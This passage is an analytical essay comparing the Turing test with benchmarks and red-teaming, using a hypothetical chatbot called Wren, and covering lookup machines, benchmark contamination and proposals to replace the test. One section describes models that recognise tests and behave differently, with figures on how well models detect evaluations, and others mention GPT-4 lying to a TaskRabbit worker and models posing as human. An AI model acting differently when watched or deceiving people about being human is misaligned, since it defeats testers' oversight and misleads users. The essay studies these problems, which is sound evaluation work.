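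Red-teaming resembles the Turing test more than benchmarks do. Red-teamers and interrogators can both follow up on suspicious answers, and their results depend heavily on their skill and time. With the same persona, LLaMa fooled 65% of the Prolific interrogators and 45% of the undergraduates. The undergraduates may have done better because they could ask about things that students at the same university would know. Reports that LLaMa "passed" or that nobody broke Wren, the hypothetical chatbot, mean little without a description of the people who did the testing.

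Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, had already noticed that recent AI research was reviving two elements of Turing's game, imitation and adversarialness, even as researchers left the test itself behind. Conversely, *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns the Turing test into an ordinary benchmark. It uses the San Diego transcripts as a fixed set of 557 pairs of dialogues, and AI judges have to say which player in each pair was human. This makes the test easy to repeat, but the judges can no longer ask questions.

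The Turing test and benchmarks differ more in their standards. In the Turing test, the machine competes with a particular person, who may be dull, distracted or unusually knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a player matches the interrogator's idea of a human, which explains how a machine can beat real people at seeming human. It also means that the standard, unlike a benchmark's answer key, will change as people learn what to expect from chatbots.

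People also write the answer keys for benchmarks, though. In *Human Tests for Machine Models*, Kohavi and Weichselbraun studied the online records of BIG-bench and found that contributors had built tasks around their own lay ideas of language and intelligence. A benchmark builder's assumptions enter before the test begins and are easier to overlook than those of a Turing test interrogator, which enter during the conversation and which anyone can read in the transcript.

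The judge in Turing's game doesn't know who wrote what, a protection that many human gradings of AI answers lack. *A moral Turing test*, published by Google DeepMind, reports experiments in which people read justifications for moral choices and tried to tell whether a person or a model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. They were also less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. Someone grading Wren's advice might therefore mark it down for sounding like a machine, even if it was good.

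Failures also count differently in the two kinds of test. In the games where GPT-4.5 had the persona, 69 interrogators correctly chose the person, some no doubt by luck. Those games lower the machine's average in a Turing test, but it still passes comfortably. If a red team had got 69 forbidden answers out of Wren, the developer would have 69 things to fix. Testers use averages to learn what usually happens, but they look at single cases when one may be enough to do serious harm.

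### Block's machine becomes affordable

Block imagined a machine that held a conversation by looking up stored replies. The usual objection was that nobody could build it, but anyone can build the equivalent for a fixed benchmark. The multiple-choice benchmark MMLU has 15,908 questions with four options each, so each answer takes two bits and the whole key fits into about four kilobytes. A program would also need a short code for recognising each question, but would still be smaller than a digital photograph. It would get a perfect score without any knowledge of medicine or law.

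Block's thought experiment has become a practical worry because test answers can leak into a model's training data. This contamination is usually accidental. A model trained on some of the answers works partly like Block's machine, by looking up stored replies, so its score mixes ability with lookup.

Shieber replied that an open conversation has too many possible questions for any store of replies. His argument works well for the models of 2025. LLaMa 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which hold about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 43. On Shieber's assumption of one bit per character, a lookup machine of LLaMa's size would run out of stored replies after about 43 characters of questioning, or one short sentence. LLaMa therefore could not have conversed for fifteen minutes by looking up stored replies.

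His argument doesn't work for MMLU, because everyone knows its questions in advance. But it does support the remedy of generating new questions, as long as they come from a set too large for a model to have stored all the answers.

Block's other suggestion, a hybrid of stored phrases and ELIZA-like tricks, is harder to dismiss. Language models have absorbed many stock phrases, and a persona with little to say makes evasion look natural. Segersven and Henttonen think that objections like Block's underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. They see the game as a test of whether a player can pass as a member of a particular community, a skill people normally learn by living in that community. ELIZA's results give them some support, since ELIZA, which relies on those tricks alone, won only 23% of the five-minute games and 17% of the longer ones.

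### A smaller cheat

Shieber's reply helps much less against a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Such a model only needs a way to recognise tests and a behaviour for each case. Unlike an enormous store of replies, this takes very little space, so physical limits don't rule it out.

The statistical half of the argument also fails, because if every conversation in the sample looks like a test to the model, a larger sample only measures more precisely how the model behaves when tested.

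In Shieber's example of an interactive proof, the prover can't bluff because it doesn't know which of two graphs the verifier shuffled. This suggests that a tester of an AI system would need to hide which conversations are tests. If a model could not tell tests from real use, it would misbehave at the same rate in both, and testers could again estimate that rate by ordinary sampling.

Current tests fall well short of this. The AUROC figures from EvalDetectBench can be read as results of an imitation game with the roles reversed, in which the model is the interrogator and the tester tries to pass off a test as real use. Given one test record and one real record, the models would pick out the test in 76 to 89% of pairs. The testers would therefore fool the models in 11 to 24% of pairs, at best doing about as well against them as ELIZA did against people in the five-minute games.

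### A game about lying

In 19% of the San Diego games, the interrogator asked whether the player was human. Jones and Bergen note that a model given no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. UC San Diego quotes Jones as saying that the Turing test "is a game about lying for the models" and that they seem to be very good at it.

Unlike a machine taking the Turing test, a product like Wren should truthfully answer "no" when a user asks whether it is a person, and a red-teamer who got a "yes" would report a failure. When GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker in 2023 that it had a vision impairment, it passed a very short Turing test, and safety researchers cited the exchange as a warning.

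Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, makes the related objection that a machine's success at deceiving people is the wrong basis for calling it intelligent. He proposes looking instead at how communities come to ascribe intelligence to a system. He also observes that reports of programs passing the test have had relatively little effect on AI research, although almost every textbook discusses the test.

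GPT-4.5's success is weak evidence of a propensity to lie, since the researchers told it to pose as a human. The games measured its ability to pass as human, which could be dangerous. Jones and Bergen mention the risks of misinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). They borrow Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" for machines with this ability.

Wren's developer could therefore use a Turing test like the virology questions, to test for an ability it would rather Wren did not have. It would give Wren a good persona to elicit its best performance, and treat a pass as the alarming result. If Wren passed, the developer could no longer argue that Wren is incapable of fraud by text message, and would have to rely on safeguards, such as training Wren to refuse to pose as a real person.

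Fraudsters often need to imitate a particular person, and Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with a version of the Turing test. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues act as interrogators. In ten rounds the system competed with another friend who was imitating the researcher, and interrogators chose the system in seven. In 20 rounds it competed with the real researcher, and they chose the researcher in 13. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so it is too early to say how good such imitations are. The rules also discouraged the kind of personal questions a suspicious relative would ask.

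### Keep it, retire it or replace it

Jones and Bergen want to keep the Turing test as a complement to benchmarks. A benchmark usually covers a narrow subject with the same questions every time, and a model may score well because it memorized answers or found a shortcut. An interrogator in a Turing test can ask about anything and follow up on a weak answer. Jones and Bergen don't claim that the test measures intelligence directly, and they think no single test could. Bergen says the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

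*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) defends a stricter version of the test. It argues that AI easily deceives people in simple set-ups, but that a more structured test with two simultaneous chats is better at exposing it. Models passed the San Diego experiment, which also used two simultaneous chats, so the format alone doesn't guarantee a hard test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that early researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky saw Turing's proposal as a way to define the problem of AI and never thought of running it, and that practical contests became the dominant idea only in the 1990s. On that reading, the test served as an early warning, and no experiment can make it obsolete.

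In October 2025 speakers at the Royal Society in London marked the paper's 75th anniversary by proposing to retire the test. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports their reasons. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, thought that ELIZA had already undermined the test by showing this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that society was betting heavily on AI partly because language models arguably pass it. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that scientific papers should have a half-life, and that Turing's needed a fairly short one. (Hawes (2026), in *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Turing Test*, later drew on the talks for a position paper about how to discuss machine intelligence differently.)

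The speakers have a strong case against treating a pass as proof of intelligence. Their case is much weaker against using the test to measure deception, because the tester then wants to know how easily a machine can fool people. One of them, the Cambridge professor Sarah Dillon, called the test irrelevant because language models only predict sequences and give "the most obvious thing that's going to come next". That is hard to reconcile with a model that solves research-level mathematics problems. She argues more convincingly that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some human intellectual operations.

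Rapaport would keep Turing's idea but conclude less from a pass. He thinks it matters more whether people take a model to be intelligent than whether it is. But he considers the test irrelevant to whether they should accept the model's answers at face value. For example, a person who mistakes Wren for a doctor has learned nothing about whether Wren's medical advice is right.

A third group wants new tests. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, describes a Cambridge conference whose participants agreed that Turing's test was not dead but had become a limiting metaphor. They wanted a range of tests, including some that examine how a system reaches an answer. Response times and patterns of error, for example, may help show whether it reasoned, retrieved the answer or guessed. Such tests would partly answer Block's complaint, though a tester would still have to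 infer the process from behaviour. The participants also wanted tests of how efficiently a system learns in an unfamiliar environment, and reports on its energy use.

José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues developed a related proposal in *Science* in August 2026. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI, they accept that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. But they think its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes how people talk about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They suggest evaluating AI from three standpoints:

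- **Diversity** asks whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of placing all systems on one ladder that leads to human level and beyond.
- **Partnership** asks whether people who work with the system become more capable, or come to depend on it and lose skills.
- **Systemicity** asks whether a use of AI benefits society as a whole, including people who never use it and effects that take years to appear.

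Each of these is closer to what a buyer or regulator needs to know about Wren than the imitation game is. A hospital doesn't care whether Wren could pass for a nurse if Wren is bad at calculating doses. Before release, Wren's developer could use tasks from a role to check much of Wren's fitness for it. But it might take a year to find out whether programmers who use Wren lose the ability to spot their own mistakes, and effects on a whole profession can't appear until many people in it use Wren. Trials with small groups could give some early evidence, but most of the answers would have to come from following the system after its release.
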